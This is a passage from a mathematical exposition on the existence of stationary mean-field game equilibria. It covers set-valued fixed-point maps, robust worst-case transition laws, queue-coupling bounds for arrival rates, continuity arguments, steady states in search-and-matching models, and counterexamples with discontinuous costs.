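The proof relies on computing transition probabilities from the input f. If they depended on the output g instead, the balance equations would contain products of g with functions of g, and an average of two solutions might not be a solution.

Without randomisation, Φ(f) would contain only two distributions in the drivers' example, one where everyone rests and one where a third do. Adlakha and colleagues therefore require a unique optimal strategy when they look for equilibria in pure strategies. This requirement is often reasonable when actions are amounts of money. In one of their examples, firms invest to improve product quality, and each extra unit of investment raises the chance of an improvement by less, so each firm has a single best amount to invest. Φ(f) is then the set of invariant distributions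 of one chain, which is convex even if it has more than one member, because linear equations define it.

For finitely many states and actions, Neumann shows that the optimal randomised strategies are all the mixtures of the optimal deterministic ones, which form their convex hull. If agents can also get from any state to any other under every strategy, the equilibrium distributions are the fixed points of a set-valued map that depends only on the deterministic strategies. The drivers' interval of shares from ⅓ to 1 has this structure, since its endpoints come from the two deterministic rules.

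One can also treat the frequencies as the unknown. According to Elokda and colleagues, Jovanovic and Rosenthal did this in their original model of anonymous sequential games, where a *distributional strategy* is a joint distribution over states and actions. Optimality requires the distribution to give no weight to suboptimal actions, and stationarity requires it to satisfy the balance equations. With the aggregates computed from the input, both requirements are linear, so the distributions that meet them form a convex set.

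Elokda and colleagues find distributional strategies less natural than ordinary ones because they describe the population's behaviour without specifying what an individual does. The objection has some merit as a matter of interpretation, but little is lost mathematically, since dividing the frequency of a state-action pair by the frequency of the state gives the probability of the action, except in states that nobody occupies. Joint distributions of states and actions are also sometimes unavoidable. In a model by Adlakha and colleagues, firms become more efficient with experience and the market price depends on how much every firm produces, so the population distribution has to include output as well as experience.

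The same idea works with continuous states. In *Existence of Optimal Stationary Singular Controls and Mean Field Game Equilibria* (2024), the unknown is a pair of measures. An agent takes one pair as given and chooses another from a compact convex set. The objective is linear in the chosen pair, so the best choices form a convex set, and the Fan-Glicksberg theorem gives a fixed point.

### Adding a worst-case transition law

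*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) extends the method to agents who do not know exactly how their actions affect their state. The motivation is software agents that learn in a simulator and then operate in a world that differs from it. For each state x, action a and population distribution f, there is a set of possible probability distributions for the next state. Agents choose the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff over these possibilities.

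An equilibrium is a triple (f, ξ, p) of a population distribution, a strategy and a worst-case transition law. The strategy must have the best worst-case payoff given f, p must be a law that attains this worst case, and f must be invariant when agents use ξ and their states change according to p. With a discount factor γ, the optimal worst-case value v satisfies

v(x) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(x′)[r(x,a,x′,f) + γv(x′)],

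where P ranges over the possible distributions of the next state. This equation has a unique solution by Banach's theorem. Wang uses it to define the correspondence

(f, ξ, p) → Inv(ξ,p) × BR(f) × WC(f).

Inv(ξ,p) is the set of invariant distributions under the strategy ξ and transition law p. BR(f) contains the strategies that choose only maximising actions in every state, and WC(f) contains the transition laws that attain the minimum for every state and action.

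Each factor is convex for the same reasons as in the other maps. Inv(ξ,p) is defined by linear equations, any randomisation among maximising actions is also a best response, and the set of minimisers is convex because the objective is linear in P and the feasible set is convex. As before, the invariant distributions are computed from the input. If the correspondence instead returned each new strategy with its own invariant distributions, its values need not be convex, as the drivers' example shows.

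The correspondence's value is a product, so it includes every pair of a best response and a worst-case law, even if the two were chosen separately. The proof must show that all these pairs are compatible. Suppose ξ belongs to BR(f) and p belongs to WC(f). Substituting them into the equation for v turns both the maximum and the minimum into averages under ξ and p, so v is also the value of following ξ when p is the transition law. No possible law gives ξ less than v, and no strategy can guarantee more than v. Hence ξ is optimal, and p is a worst case for it.

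The fixed points here may be only some of the equilibria. Wang's definition of equilibrium evaluates payoffs for an agent whose initial state is drawn from f, so it does not restrict behaviour in states that the agent can never reach. Members of BR(f) must choose well in those states too. This does not affect an existence proof, which needs only one fixed point.

Wang assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend continuously on f. The set of possible distributions must be nonempty, compact and convex for each state and action, and must vary continuously with f. Kakutani's theorem then applies. In games that end at a fixed date, one can construct an equilibrium backwards from the last period, as Langner and colleagues did in 2024. This method doesn't work for infinite games because they have no last period.

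The existence result is weaker evidence about large finite populations than its counterpart without uncertainty. Wang gives a counterexample with two states, 0 and 1, in which any transition is possible. An agent can opt out and earn nothing, or participate and earn 1 − c × (share of agents in state 1). With everyone in state 0, participating earns 1 per period, and it is an equilibrium because no transition of a single agent can change the population's shares. With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, participating is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the game with N players, however, everyone moves to state 1 after the first period in the worst case. Participating is then worth 1 − 9 = −8, so a player gains 8 by opting out, however large N is. Wang recovers the usual approximation by also assuming that, as N grows, a player who deviates faces nearly the same transitions and population as in the mean-field model.

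### What each map must assume

The maps differ in how much of the population's behaviour they resolve before the fixed-point theorem takes over.

| Map | Coordinates | Returns | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (Yang and colleagues) | Strategy and switching payoff | Optimal strategies; payoff on arrival | One invariant distribution for each ξ and κ; one κ for each ξ; both vary continuously; a compact set of strategies that R maps into itself |
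| SE (Elokda and colleagues) | Strategy and distribution | One-step best responses; next period's distribution | Finitely many states and actions; continuous rewards and transitions |
| Φ (Adlakha and colleagues) | Distribution | Invariant distributions under optimal strategies | Continuity; randomisation over finitely many actions or a unique optimal strategy; with unboundedly many states, conditions that keep large states rare |
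| Robust map (Wang) | Distribution, strategy and transition law | Invariant distributions; best responses; worst-case laws | Finitely many states and actions; continuous rewards; convex, compact sets of possible transitions that vary continuously |

SE assumes the least about long-run behaviour, but it relies on a finite state space, where the set of all strategies and distributions is automatically compact. Φ allows for several invariant distributions, provided at least one optimal strategy has one. R needs a single arrival rate for each strategy. If a strategy were compatible with two arrival rates, say 0.6 and 0.7, R would have to return the payoffs on arrival for both. The payoffs in between might not occur, so the values of R might not be convex.

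## How a strategy determines the arrival rate

The map R uses κ(ξ), the only arrival rate that gives an average of β agents per location when agents follow ξ. We found it for the food-truck game by summing a series, but there is no general formula. In the appendices to their preprint, Yang and colleagues prove that each pair (ξ,κ) has one invariant distribution, that exactly one κ gives this average, and that this κ depends continuously on ξ. They do most of this by comparing a location with two queues whose steady states are known exactly.

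### A location between two queues

In an *M/M/∞ queue*, customers arrive in a Poisson process with rate κ, begin service at once, and leave at rate s each. The two Ms stand for memoryless arrivals and service times, and ∞ for the unlimited number of servers. With n customers present, departures occur at rate sn, so the steady-state probabilities π(n) of having n customers satisfy κπ(n−1) = snπ(n). Hence π(n) is proportional to (κ/s)ⁿ/n!, so π is the Poisson distribution with mean κ/s.

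If all agents leave whenever their clocks ring, a location is a queue of this kind with s = λ. If all agents choose to stay, only mortality removes them, and the location is a queue with s = λ(1 − γ). For any other strategy, the departure rate λn(1 − γξ(z,n)) lies between λn(1 − γ) and λn, which suggests that the number of agents lies between the numbers in these two queues. Yang and colleagues prove this by *coupling* two copies of the location, which means driving both with the same chance events, as in their lemma on continuation payoffs.

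We compare an emptier copy of the location, with strategy ξ and arrival rate κ, to a fuller copy with strategy ξ₀ and arrival rate κ₀. We assume that ξ₀ ≥ ξ in every state, κ₀ ≥ κ, and the fuller copy starts with at least as many agents. The resource level jumps in both copies at the same time. When an agent arrives at the fuller copy, one also arrives at the emptier copy with probability κ/κ₀, and the emptier copy has no other arrivals.

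The number of agents in each copy changes by at most one at a time, so the emptier copy can overtake the fuller one only from a tie. At a tie, both copies are in the same state (z,n), and agents in the emptier copy are at least as likely to leave. Every departure from the fuller copy can therefore be matched with a simultaneous departure from the emptier copy, which may also have additional departures. For example, suppose that each copy holds three agents, with λ = 1 and γ = ½, and that agents always leave in the emptier copy and always choose to stay in the fuller one. Clocks ring at a total rate of 3 in each copy. Every ring removes an agent from the emptier copy, and half of these rings also remove one from the fuller copy.

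This argument holds however ξ varies with n. The order would still hold if agents stayed only in large crowds, or only in groups of even size, because we only need to compare the two strategies when both copies are in the same state.

The coupling shows that the location has exactly one invariant distribution. The chain can get from any state to any other, so it is enough to show that it returns to the empty state in finite expected time. Whenever the fuller queue is empty, so is the location. If that queue has mean length m = κ/(λ(1 − γ)), a new empty spell starts in it every e^m/κ units of time on average. With κ = 0.768 in the food-truck game, this is about 6 units. In the Manhattan study m can be as large as 80,000, which makes the bound enormous, but any finite bound is enough for the proof.

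The coupling also bounds the average number of agents. Write φ(ξ,κ) = Σ nπ(z,n) for this mean occupancy. Since the location stays between the two queues,

κ/λ ≤ φ(ξ,κ) ≤ κ/(λ(1 − γ)).

Once we know that the mean is finite, counting departures gives the same bounds. Arrivals balance departures in the steady state, so

κ = λ Σ n(1 − γξ(z,n)) π(z,n),

and the factor 1 − γξ(z,n) is always between 1 − γ and 1.

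### One arrival rate for each strategy

The density condition is φ(ξ,κ) = β. By the two bounds, any κ that satisfies it lies in the interval

[βλ(1 − γ), βλ].

The arrival rate κ can reach both endpoints of the interval [βλ(1 − γ), βλ]. If all agents choose to stay, the only arrivals are newcomers who replace the dead, and κ = βλ(1 − γ). If all agents leave at every ring, each ring produces an arrival somewhere, and κ = βλ. The interval runs from 2 to 400 arrivals a day per region in the Manhattan study, and from 0.5 to 1 in the food-truck game. The preprint misprints the lower endpoint once, as βλ(1 − β).

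To show that only one κ in the interval works, Yang and colleagues prove that mean occupancy rises strictly with κ. The coupling proves part of this, that the mean never falls as κ rises, because if κ₁ < κ₂ and agents use the same strategy in both copies, the copy with κ₂ always has at least as many agents.

We still have to show that the means under κ₁ and κ₂ cannot be equal. For each resource level z and each n ≥ 1, the probability that the level is z and at least n agents are present is at least as large under κ₂ as under κ₁. The mean is the sum of these probabilities over z and n, so if the means are equal, all the probabilities are equal and the two invariant distributions are the same. But then the locations lose agents at the same rate, λ Σ n(1 − γξ(z,n))π(z,n), in both cases, and this rate would have to equal both κ₁ and κ₂. Yang and colleagues reach the contradiction from the balance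 equations instead. If one π satisfied them for two arrival rates, then π(z,n) would equal π(z,n−1) for every n, which is impossible for a probability distribution over infinitely many states.

The function φ is at most β at the lower end of the interval and at least β at the upper end. If φ is continuous in κ, the intermediate value theorem gives a solution κ(ξ) to φ(ξ,κ) = β, and strict monotonicity makes it unique.

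The same facts justify how Yang and colleagues compute κ. They cut off the state space at a large number of agents and then search by bisection, raising κ when the mean is too low and lowering it when the mean is too high. For Manhattan, twenty steps narrow the interval from 398 arrivals a day to less than 0.001.

The coupling also shows that κ(ξ) is non-increasing in ξ. If ξ₀ ≥ ξ in every state, occupancy at any given κ is at least as high under ξ₀, so κ(ξ₀) ≤ κ(ξ). For example, κ falls from 0.768 to 0.580 as food trucks stay more often.

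### Continuity of the invariant distribution

We still have to show that φ is continuous, and we start by showing that π is. Yang and colleagues adapt an approach from *Parametric continuity of stationary distributions* (Le Van and Stachurski, 2007), which gives general conditions under which the long-run distribution of a Markov model varies continuously with its parameters. They describe π as the solution of a maximisation problem and apply Berge's theorem.

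For any probability distribution ν over states, let (νQ)(z,n) be the net flow of probability into the state (z,n) per unit of time, that is, inflow minus outflow. Define

Λ(ξ,κ,ν) = −Σ |(νQ)(z,n)| / (n + 1),

where the flows depend on ξ and κ. Λ is never positive. It is zero exactly when every net flow is zero, which means that ν is invariant. There is only one invariant distribution, so π is the unique maximiser of Λ.

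Without the weight 1/(n + 1), Λ could be discontinuous. Suppose that there is one resource level, that λ = 1 and that everyone leaves at every ring. Let ν_k put probability 1 − 1/k on an empty location and 1/k on a location with k agents. As k grows, ν_k converges to the distribution that puts probability 1 on an empty location. But agents leave the crowded state at total rate k, so probability flows from that state to the next lower one at rate k × 1/k = 1 for every k. The unweighted sum of absolute flows is therefore 2 + 2κ for every k ≥ 3, while for an empty location it is 2κ. Dividing by n + 1 cancels the growth of the departure rate, so the extra flow contributes about 2/k, which tends to 0.

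With the weight, Λ is not only continuous but Lipschitz. If ξ changes by at most ε in every state, Λ changes by at most 2λγε. If κ changes by ε, Λ changes by at most 2ε. If the probabilities in ν change by a total of ε, Λ changes by at most

(2M + 2(β + 1)λ)ε,

where M is the largest total rate at which the resource leaves any one level. The preprint has M in place of 2M, which is slightly too small for empty locations, but any finite constant will do.

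Berge's theorem also requires a compact set of candidates ν. Yang and colleagues take all the invariant distributions that arise from any strategy and any κ in the interval, together with their limits. By the coupling, the number of agents at a location never exceeds the number in a queue with the highest arrival rate, βλ, and the lowest service rate, λ(1 − γ). The steady state of this queue is Poisson with mean β/(1 − γ), so the probability of more than k agents is at most the corresponding Poisson probability for every ξ and κ. The family is therefore tight, and its closure is compact by Prohorov's theorem. Berge's theorem then implies that π(ξ,κ) is jointly continuous in ξ and κ.

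A more elementary proof of the same conclusion uses neither Λ nor its weight. Let ξ_k → ξ in every state and κ_k → κ, and let π_k be the corresponding invariant distributions. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a probability distribution ν. The balance equation for a state (z,n) involves only that state, the states one agent above and below it, and the other resource levels with n agents. It therefore has finitely many terms and still holds in the limit. Hence ν is invariant for ξ and κ, and by uniqueness ν = π(ξ,κ). Every convergent subsequence has this limit, so the whole sequence converges to π(ξ,κ).

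This version proves slightly more. It only assumes that the strategies converge state by state. Because π is continuous and the set of all strategies is compact in that topology, π is uniformly continuous. Yang and colleagues assert uniform continuity, but they measure the distance between strategies by the largest difference in any state. The set of all strategies is not compact in that distance, so Berge's theorem by itself gives only ordinary continuity.

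### From the distribution to its mean

A mean can jump even when the distribution changes continuously. The distributions ν_k above all have mean k × 1/k = 1, but their limit, an empty location, has mean 0. To rule this out, the proof must show that very crowded states contribute little to the mean under every strategy, which is called uniform integrability.

The Poisson bound provides it. If π₁ and π₂ are the invariant distributions for two pairs (ξ₁,κ₁) and (ξ₂,κ₂), and π̂ is the Poisson distribution with mean β/(1 − γ), then for every k

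|φ(ξ₁,κ₁) − φ(ξ₂,κ₂)| ≤ k‖π₁ − π₂‖ + 2 Σ nπ̂(n), summed over n > k,

where ‖π₁ − π₂‖ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The first term covers states with at most k agents, and the second covers the rest. We can choose k to make the second term as small as we like, and then bring the two pairs close enough together to make the first term small as well. In the food-truck game β/(1 − γ) = 2, and with k = 10 the second term is only about 0.0002.

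For Manhattan, the bounding queue holds an average of 80,000 drivers per region, two hundred times the actual density. This bound is too loose to estimate crowding, but the proof requires only one queue with a finite mean that dominates the location under every strategy, and no such queue would exist if γ were 1.

Berge's theorem, applied again, shows that κ(ξ) is continuous in ξ, because κ(ξ) is the unique maximiser over the interval of the jointly continuous function −|β − φ(ξ,κ)|. Since π is also continuous, the invariant distribution used in R, π(ξ,κ(ξ)), varies continuously with ξ.

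### Keeping the arrival rate as a coordinate

Yang and colleagues need a unique κ because the arrival rate in R is a function of the strategy. The following alternative, which is not from a published source, proves existence without requiring κ to be unique.

Let κ be a third coordinate, restricted to [βλ(1 − γ), βλ], and let the map return

κ′ = κ + β − φ(ξ,κ),

*clipped* to the interval. Clipping replaces a value below the interval by the lower endpoint and a value above it by the upper endpoint. (κ is a rate and β − φ is a number of agents, so we multiply the difference by 1 per unit of time. Any other positive rate would do.) The map raises the arrival rate when locations are too empty and lowers it when they are too full. The full correspondence is

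(ξ,κ,V_sw) → OPT(ξ,κ,V_sw) × {clipped κ′} × {payoff on arrival},

where the payoff on arrival is now computed with the input κ instead of κ(ξ). The new factor is a single number that varies continuously with ξ and κ, so it preserves both convex values and the closed graph.

At a fixed point inside the interval, κ = κ′, so φ = β. The endpoints need a separate check, because clipping might hold κ there even if the density is wrong.

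- At κ = βλ(1 − γ), a fixed point requires κ′ ≤ κ, so φ ≥ β. But the upper bound on occupancy gives φ ≤ κ/(λ(1 − γ)) = β. Hence φ = β.
- At κ = βλ, a fixed point requires κ′ ≥ κ, so φ ≤ β. But the lower bound gives φ ≥ κ/λ = β. Again φ = β.

Every fixed point therefore satisfies the density condition. Conversely, in every equilibrium κ lies in the interval and φ = β, so the map returns the same κ. The fixed points are exactly the mean-field equilibria, as they are for R.

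In the food-truck game with q = 0, mean occupancy is 2κe^κ/(2e^κ − 1). At the lower endpoint, κ = 0.5, mean occupancy is 0.718 and the map gives 0.782. At the upper endpoint, κ = 1, mean occupancy is 1.225 and the map gives 0.775. Applying the map repeatedly from κ = 0.6 gives 0.773 and then 0.768, which is κ(ξ) to three decimals. The existence proof does not depend on this convergence.

This argument uses the continuity of φ and its two bounds, but not its monotonicity. Existence therefore does not require κ to be unique, although uniqueness removes a coordinate and makes bisection reliable. The clipped map would be useful in a variant of the game where survival became less likely as arrivals became more frequent. More arrivals could then lower occupancy, and several arrival rates might be compatible with one strategy. The values of R might then not be convex, but the clipped map would still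 return one number. With the clipped map, however, the remaining steps of the proof must hold for every κ in the interval, not just for κ(ξ).

### Rates that shrink to zero

Both maps require an invariant distribution that varies continuously, and continuity can fail when transitions become arbitrarily slow. Suppose that a neighbourhood turns from busy to quiet at rate a and from quiet to busy at rate b. If either rate is positive, the only invariant distribution puts probability b/(a + b) on busy. This probability is ½ for every k if a = b = 1/k, and ⅔ for every k if a = 1/k and b = 2/k. As k grows, both pairs of rates converge to a = b = 0, where the neighbourhood never changes and every distribution is invariant. No choice of distribution at this limit makes the invariant distribution a continuous function of the rates.

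The distribution is also very sensitive to the rates near the limit. With a = b = 0.001, raising b by 0.002 moves the busy share from ½ to ¾. Existence still holds for any fixed positive rates, however small, but small errors in measuring them can change the steady state greatly.

Only the last step of the elementary continuity proof fails. The limit ν still satisfies the balance equations, but these no longer have a unique solution. The location game avoids this problem because no strategy can reduce its transition rates to zero. The resource rates μ_zy are positive constants, the arrival rate is at least βλ(1 − γ), and agents depart at a rate of at least λn(1 − γ).

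The problem can arise in games where agents control their own transitions. If drivers choose both how often to start work and how often to stop, they can choose rates close to zero. Strategies with different long-run shares of working drivers can then converge to the same strategy, "never change". The set of all invariant distributions is still convex, and with finitely many states, the map from strategies to these sets has a closed graph whenever the transition rates are continuous. Maps that return the whole set, such as Φ in the work of Adlakha and colleagues, can therefore work for such games.

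### Steady states in matching models

Search-and-matching models in economics involve a similar step. In these models, people search for partners, as workers search for firms, and leave the pool of searchers when they match. The composition of the pool depends on who accepts whom, just as κ depends on ξ.

Shimer and Smith (2000), in *Assortative Matching and Search*, prove that an equilibrium exists with a continuum of types. Let ℓ(x) be the density of people of type x and u(x) the density of those who are unmatched. Let α(x,y) be the share of meetings between types x and y that lead to a match. Matches dissolve at rate δ, and ρ measures how fast people meet. In a steady state, each type loses as many matches as it gains:

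δ(ℓ(x) − u(x)) = ρu(x) ∫ α(x,y)u(y) dy.

The crucial step is Shimer and Smith's fundamental matching lemma, which states that for each α exactly one density u solves this equation, and that u depends continuously on α. This corresponds to the existence, uniqueness and continuity of κ(ξ), but it is harder to prove. In the location game, κ is a single number, and the balance equations are linear in π once κ is fixed. Here the equation multiplies u(x) by u(y), and there is one unknown for each of a continuum of types. In a 1997 working-paper version, Shimer and Smith explain that they could not apply the implicit function theorem directly, because the derivative it requires is never both continuous and invertible, so they adapted the theorem's proof.

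The rest of the argument is simpler than for the location game. The value of being unmatched determines which matches people accept, those matches determine u, and u determines new values. Ties occur, but under the paper's assumptions on output they make up a negligible share of all possible pairs, so each step is a continuous function. The proof can therefore use Schauder's theorem for functions instead of working with correspondences.

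Their lemma covers only *quadratic search*, in which doubling the number of unmatched people quadruples the number of meetings. Nöldeke and Tröger (2009) extended the existence result to linear search, in which the number of meetings only doubles. *The Balance Condition in Search-and-Matching Models* (Lauermann, Nöldeke and Tröger, 2020) proves the lemma for any search technology in which the total meeting rate m(ū) is continuous, never falls as the unmatched mass ū grows, and tends to zero as ū does.

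Their proof, like that of Yang and colleagues, reduces the problem to one number. A steady state under a general technology with speed σ is also a steady state under quadratic search with ρ = σm(ū)/ū². Writing ū_ρ for the unmatched mass under quadratic search, Lauermann and colleagues therefore look for a ρ that satisfies

ρū_ρ²/m(ū_ρ) = σ.

They show that the left-hand side rises continuously from zero to infinity, so exactly one ρ works.

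The proof relies partly on the fact that faster search never raises the number of unmatched agents of any type. With finitely many types, suppose for contradiction that the search speed ρ rises by a factor of 1.05 and that the largest increase in any type's unmatched number is by a factor of 1.01. For the type with that increase to stay in balance, its matching rate must fall by a factor of at least 1.01. Since ρ has risen, this requires the unmatched number of some other type to fall by a factor of more than 1.05 × 1.01. For that second type to stay in balance, its matching rate must rise by more than the same factor. The rise in ρ contributes only a factor of 1.05, so some type's unmatched number must have risen by a factor of more than 1.01, which contradicts the assumption that 1.01 was the largest increase.

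Lauermann and colleagues also show that none of their three conditions can be dropped. Their counterexamples use a population in which every meeting leads to a match. If its mass is 1 and both σ and the dissolution rate are 1, the balance equation is

ū + m(ū) = 1.

- If m falls from 0.6 at ū = 0.4 to 0.3 at ū = 0.7, both values of ū are steady states.
- If m jumps at ū = 0.5 from 0.2 to 0.8 and never falls elsewhere, there is no steady state, because the left-hand side jumps from 0.7 to 1.3.
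- If m equals 2 for every positive ū, there is no steady state either, because the left-hand side always exceeds 1.

Only the first example concerns uniqueness, and a clipped update shows that a steady state still exists there. Let the map return 1 − m(ū), clipped to [0,1]. If m is continuous and m(0) = 0, the map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and every fixed point is a steady state, even if m decreases in places. If m instead equals 2 everywhere, the map has a fixed point at ū = 0 that is not a steady state. The condition m(0) = 0, meaning that no meetings occur when the pool is empty, excludes such false solutions, as the two queue bounds do at the ends of the interval for κ.

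Uniqueness in this step does not make the equilibrium unique. Lauermann and colleagues point to a marriage model by Burdett and Coles in which behaviour is unique for each unmatched population and the population is unique for each pattern of behaviour, yet several steady-state equilibria may exist. Uniqueness in this step is also not always needed to prove existence. For finitely many types, Lauermann and Nöldeke (2015, *Existence of steady-state equilibria in matching models with search frictions*) and, separately, Manea proved existence without many of Shimer and Smith's assumptions about search and output. Those proofs are difficult to extend to a continuum of types, because continuity and compactness are then hard to obtain together.

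## Continuity of payoffs and of best responses

The arrival rate κ(ξ) and the invariant distribution π vary continuously with the strategy. The correspondence R has a closed graph if the continuation payoffs V_st also vary continuously, because they determine both the optimal strategies and the payoff on arrival.

### From one decision to a lifetime

Fix a strategy ξ for the other agents, the arrival rate κ(ξ) and a switching payoff V_sw. The *Bellman operator* T turns any bounded guess U for the value of a decision into a new guess:

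(TU)(z,n) = F(z,n) + γ max{ E[U(Z_τ, N_τ) | z,n], V_sw }.

T is a contraction with factor γ, and its only fixed point is the value function V. Now change ξ and V_sw slightly, and let T′ be the new operator and V′ its fixed point. Write ‖V − V′‖ for the largest difference in any state. Then

‖V − V′‖ = ‖TV − T′V′‖ ≤ ‖TV − T′V‖ + ‖T′V − T′V′‖ ≤ ‖TV − T′V‖ + γ‖V − V′‖,

and rearranging gives

‖V − V′‖ ≤ ‖TV − T′V‖ / (1 − γ).

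It is therefore enough to show that the two operators give nearly the same result when applied once to the same function V. The factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for an error that recurs at every decision. If F rose by 0.01 in every state, an agent who never leaves would gain 0.01 at each decision, which adds up to 0.2 when γ = 0.95. This total is 1/(1 − γ) = 20 times the change in F, so no smaller factor would work in general.

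### The state at the next decision

The operator depends on V_sw directly and on ξ through the state of the location when the agent's clock next rings. A maximum changes by no more than the larger of the changes in its two arguments, so only the expectation needs work. Yang and colleagues write it as an average over the time t of the next ring:

E[U(Z_τ, N_τ) | z,n] = ∫ λe^(−λt) E[U(Z_t, N_t) | z,n] dt.

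Very late rings contribute almost nothing because U is bounded. For earlier rings, Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that if all the transition rates of a Markov process converge, so does the distribution of its state at each time t. The expected value of any bounded U then converges.

A coupling argument, which is not in their paper, gives an explicit bound. Start two copies of the location in the same state, one with ξ and κ and the other with ξ′ and κ′, and let them make the same moves whenever possible. While both are in state (z,n), they separate at rate

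|κ − κ′| + λγ(n − 1)|ξ(z,n) − ξ′(z,n)|.

The singled-out agent's clock rings at rate λ. If the copies always separate at a rate of at most s, they separate before the clock rings with probability at most s/λ. If they have not separated by then, the agent finds the same state in both. The two expectations therefore differ by at most s/λ times the gap between the largest and smallest values of U.

This bound requires a limit on n. If two strategies differed by 0.01 in every state, the difference in departure rates would grow without limit as the location filled up. Yang and colleagues only consider strategies under which agents always leave when at least K_max agents are present, for a cutoff K_max that the next section derives. Any two such strategies agree in more crowded states, so we can take

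s = |κ − κ′| + λγK_max‖ξ − ξ′‖.

In the food-truck game, suppose q rises from 0.449 to 0.459 while V_sw stays at 1.435. The arrival rate falls by about 0.0018 and a lone companion's departure rate falls by 0.005, so s = 0.0068. The value of a decision ranges from 0.72 to 1.84, so the expected value at the next decision changes by at most 1.12 × 0.0068 ≈ 0.0076. Multiplying by γ = ½ and dividing by 1 − γ = ½ leaves this bound unchanged, so V changes by at most 0.0076 in any state.

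The continuation payoff V_st is the expectation of V at the next decision. It changes by at most the change in V plus the change in the expectation with V held fixed, so it is continuous in ξ and V_sw.

### An upper bound and the payoff on arrival

The bounds above require V itself to be bounded. Yang and colleagues state that V never exceeds

V̄ = ‖F‖/(1 − γ),

where ‖F‖ is the largest possible payoff at one decision, and they state it for every V_sw. This is slightly too general. If ‖F‖ = 1 and γ = 0.95, then V̄ = 20, but with V_sw = 25 an agent can get at least 0.95 × 25 = 23.75 by leaving. The error comes from a line of their proof that has the payoff on arrival where the input V_sw belongs.

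The bound does hold whenever V_sw ≤ V̄. If V exceeded V̄ somewhere, its largest value would also exceed V_sw, and the Bellman equation would give ‖V‖ ≤ ‖F‖ + γ‖V‖, which implies ‖V‖ ≤ V̄, a contradiction. The rest of the proof uses only switching payoffs of at most V̄, so the existence theorem is unaffected.

The payoff on arrival V_arr averages V_st over π. Since V_st lies between 0 and V̄,

|V_arr − V′_arr| ≤ ‖V_st − V′_st‖ + V̄‖π − π′‖,

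and both terms shrink to zero as the inputs converge. Mean occupancy needed uniform integrability at this point because n has no upper limit. Here the quantity being averaged is bounded, so the continuity of π is enough.

### The closed graph

Let ξ_m → ξ, V_m → V_sw and ζ_m → ζ, where each ζ_m is an optimal strategy when the others use ξ_m and the switching payoff is V_m. We must show that ζ is optimal when the others use ξ and the switching payoff is V_sw.

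- If V_st(z,n) > V_sw in the limit, continuity implies that staying is also strictly better for all large m. Then ζ_m(z,n) = 1 for these m, so ζ(z,n) = 1.
- If V_st(z,n) < V_sw, the same argument gives ζ(z,n) = 0.
- If V_st(z,n) = V_sw, any probability is optimal, so there is nothing to check.

Hence ζ is optimal. Since V_arr is continuous, R has a closed graph. In the food-truck game, for example, when everyone leaves a shared location, staying with one companion is worth 1.450 and leaving is worth 1.443. Staying remains better as long as neither value changes by more than 0.003.

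The same steps work when agents do not know the probabilities they face. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) considers an agent who deviates for one period and judges the deviation by its worst-case payoff. The proof shows that this payoff is jointly continuous in the deviation and the strategy everyone follows, then applies Berge's theorem and Kakutani's.

### Why best responses are not fully continuous

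Even when the graph is closed, best responses can disappear after a small change, as they do for the ninety drivers when x moves away from ⅔. At the food-truck equilibrium, an agent with one companion is indifferent between staying and leaving. If V_sw rises by a small amount D while the others' strategy stays fixed, V_st(2) rises by at most D/2, because an agent who stays can collect the higher payoff only after surviving another decision. Leaving is then strictly better, and the interval of best responses shrinks to the single point 0. If V_sw falls instead, the interval shrinks to 1. R is therefore upper hemicontinuous but not lower hemicontinuous.

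*Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, a large class of rules for choosing one best response to each input cannot be continuous unless they are trivial. Nontrivial rules in this class therefore cannot replace the best-response correspondence with a continuous function. For example, consider a rule that depends only on which actions are optimal, such as one that gives all optimal actions equal probability. This rule has finitely many possible outputs because there are finitely many sets of optimal actions. The population distributions form a connected set, and a continuous function from a connected set to finitely many points is constant.

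However, if the best response is always unique, the closed graph does give full continuity. As with the invariant distribution, every convergent subsequence of best responses has the same limit, because the graph is closed and the best response is unique. *Linear Programming Fictitious Play algorithm for Mean Field Games with optimal stopping* (2022) uses this result for a game with a compact set of choices.

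### Costs that jump

Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, give a counterexample that shows why payoffs have to be continuous. In their model, a vehicle's travel time on a road depends on the share of all vehicles there when it enters. Take two parallel roads from one origin to one destination, with these travel times:

| Share of vehicles on the road | First road | Second road |
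|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly ½ | 2 | 1 |
| Above ½ | 2 | 2 |

Let x be the share of drivers on the first road. If x < ½, the travel time is 1 on the first road and 2 on the second, so every driver prefers the first. If x ≥ ½, the times are reversed and every driver prefers the second. The best-response share is therefore 1 for x < ½ and 0 for x ≥ ½. It never equals x, so there is no equilibrium. The graph of the best response is not closed because it lacks the limit point (½, 1). Allowing drivers to randomise does not create an equilibrium, because they are never indifferent between the roads.

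With finitely many vehicles, the same two roads have an equilibrium. If 100 vehicles split evenly, those on the first road take 2 and those on the second take 1. A driver who moved from the first road to the second would raise the second road's share to 51 per cent and still take 2. In the mean-field game, one driver's move does not change the shares, so the driver would take 1 after moving.

*Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) has a counterexample in continuous time. The best response is always to play action b until some time τ and action a afterwards. If everyone does this, the share of agents in the second of two states is 1 − e^(−min(t,τ)) at time t. The best time to switch is the last time at which this share is at most ½. If everyone switches at ln 2, the share never exceeds ½, so the best response is never to switch. If nobody ever switches, the share passes ½ at ln 2, so the best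 response is to switch then. Neither strategy is therefore an equilibrium.

Cabannes and colleagues prove existence for their mean-field game by assuming that a driver's total cost is continuous in everyone's routing strategies. This is stronger than assuming that each road has a continuous travel-time function. Suppose two groups of vehicles approach a bridge by different routes. If one group arrives slightly earlier, its crossing time depends only on its own size, but if both arrive together, it depends on their combined size. A small change in earlier route choices can close the gap between the arrivals and make the first group's crossing time jump.

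The location game needs no continuity assumption on F. In the food-truck game, the payoff drops from 0.72 to 0 when a third truck arrives, but expected payoffs are still continuous. Strategies and aggregates affect an agent only through the probabilities of finding one, two or three trucks, and these probabilities change continuously.

### When survival is almost certain

Every estimate so far is finite for γ below 1, but several become useless as γ approaches 1. The value bound V̄ and the factor that multiplies errors both contain 1/(1 − γ). If two copies of a location separate before the next ring with probability at most p, and V_sw is the same for both, the bounds together give

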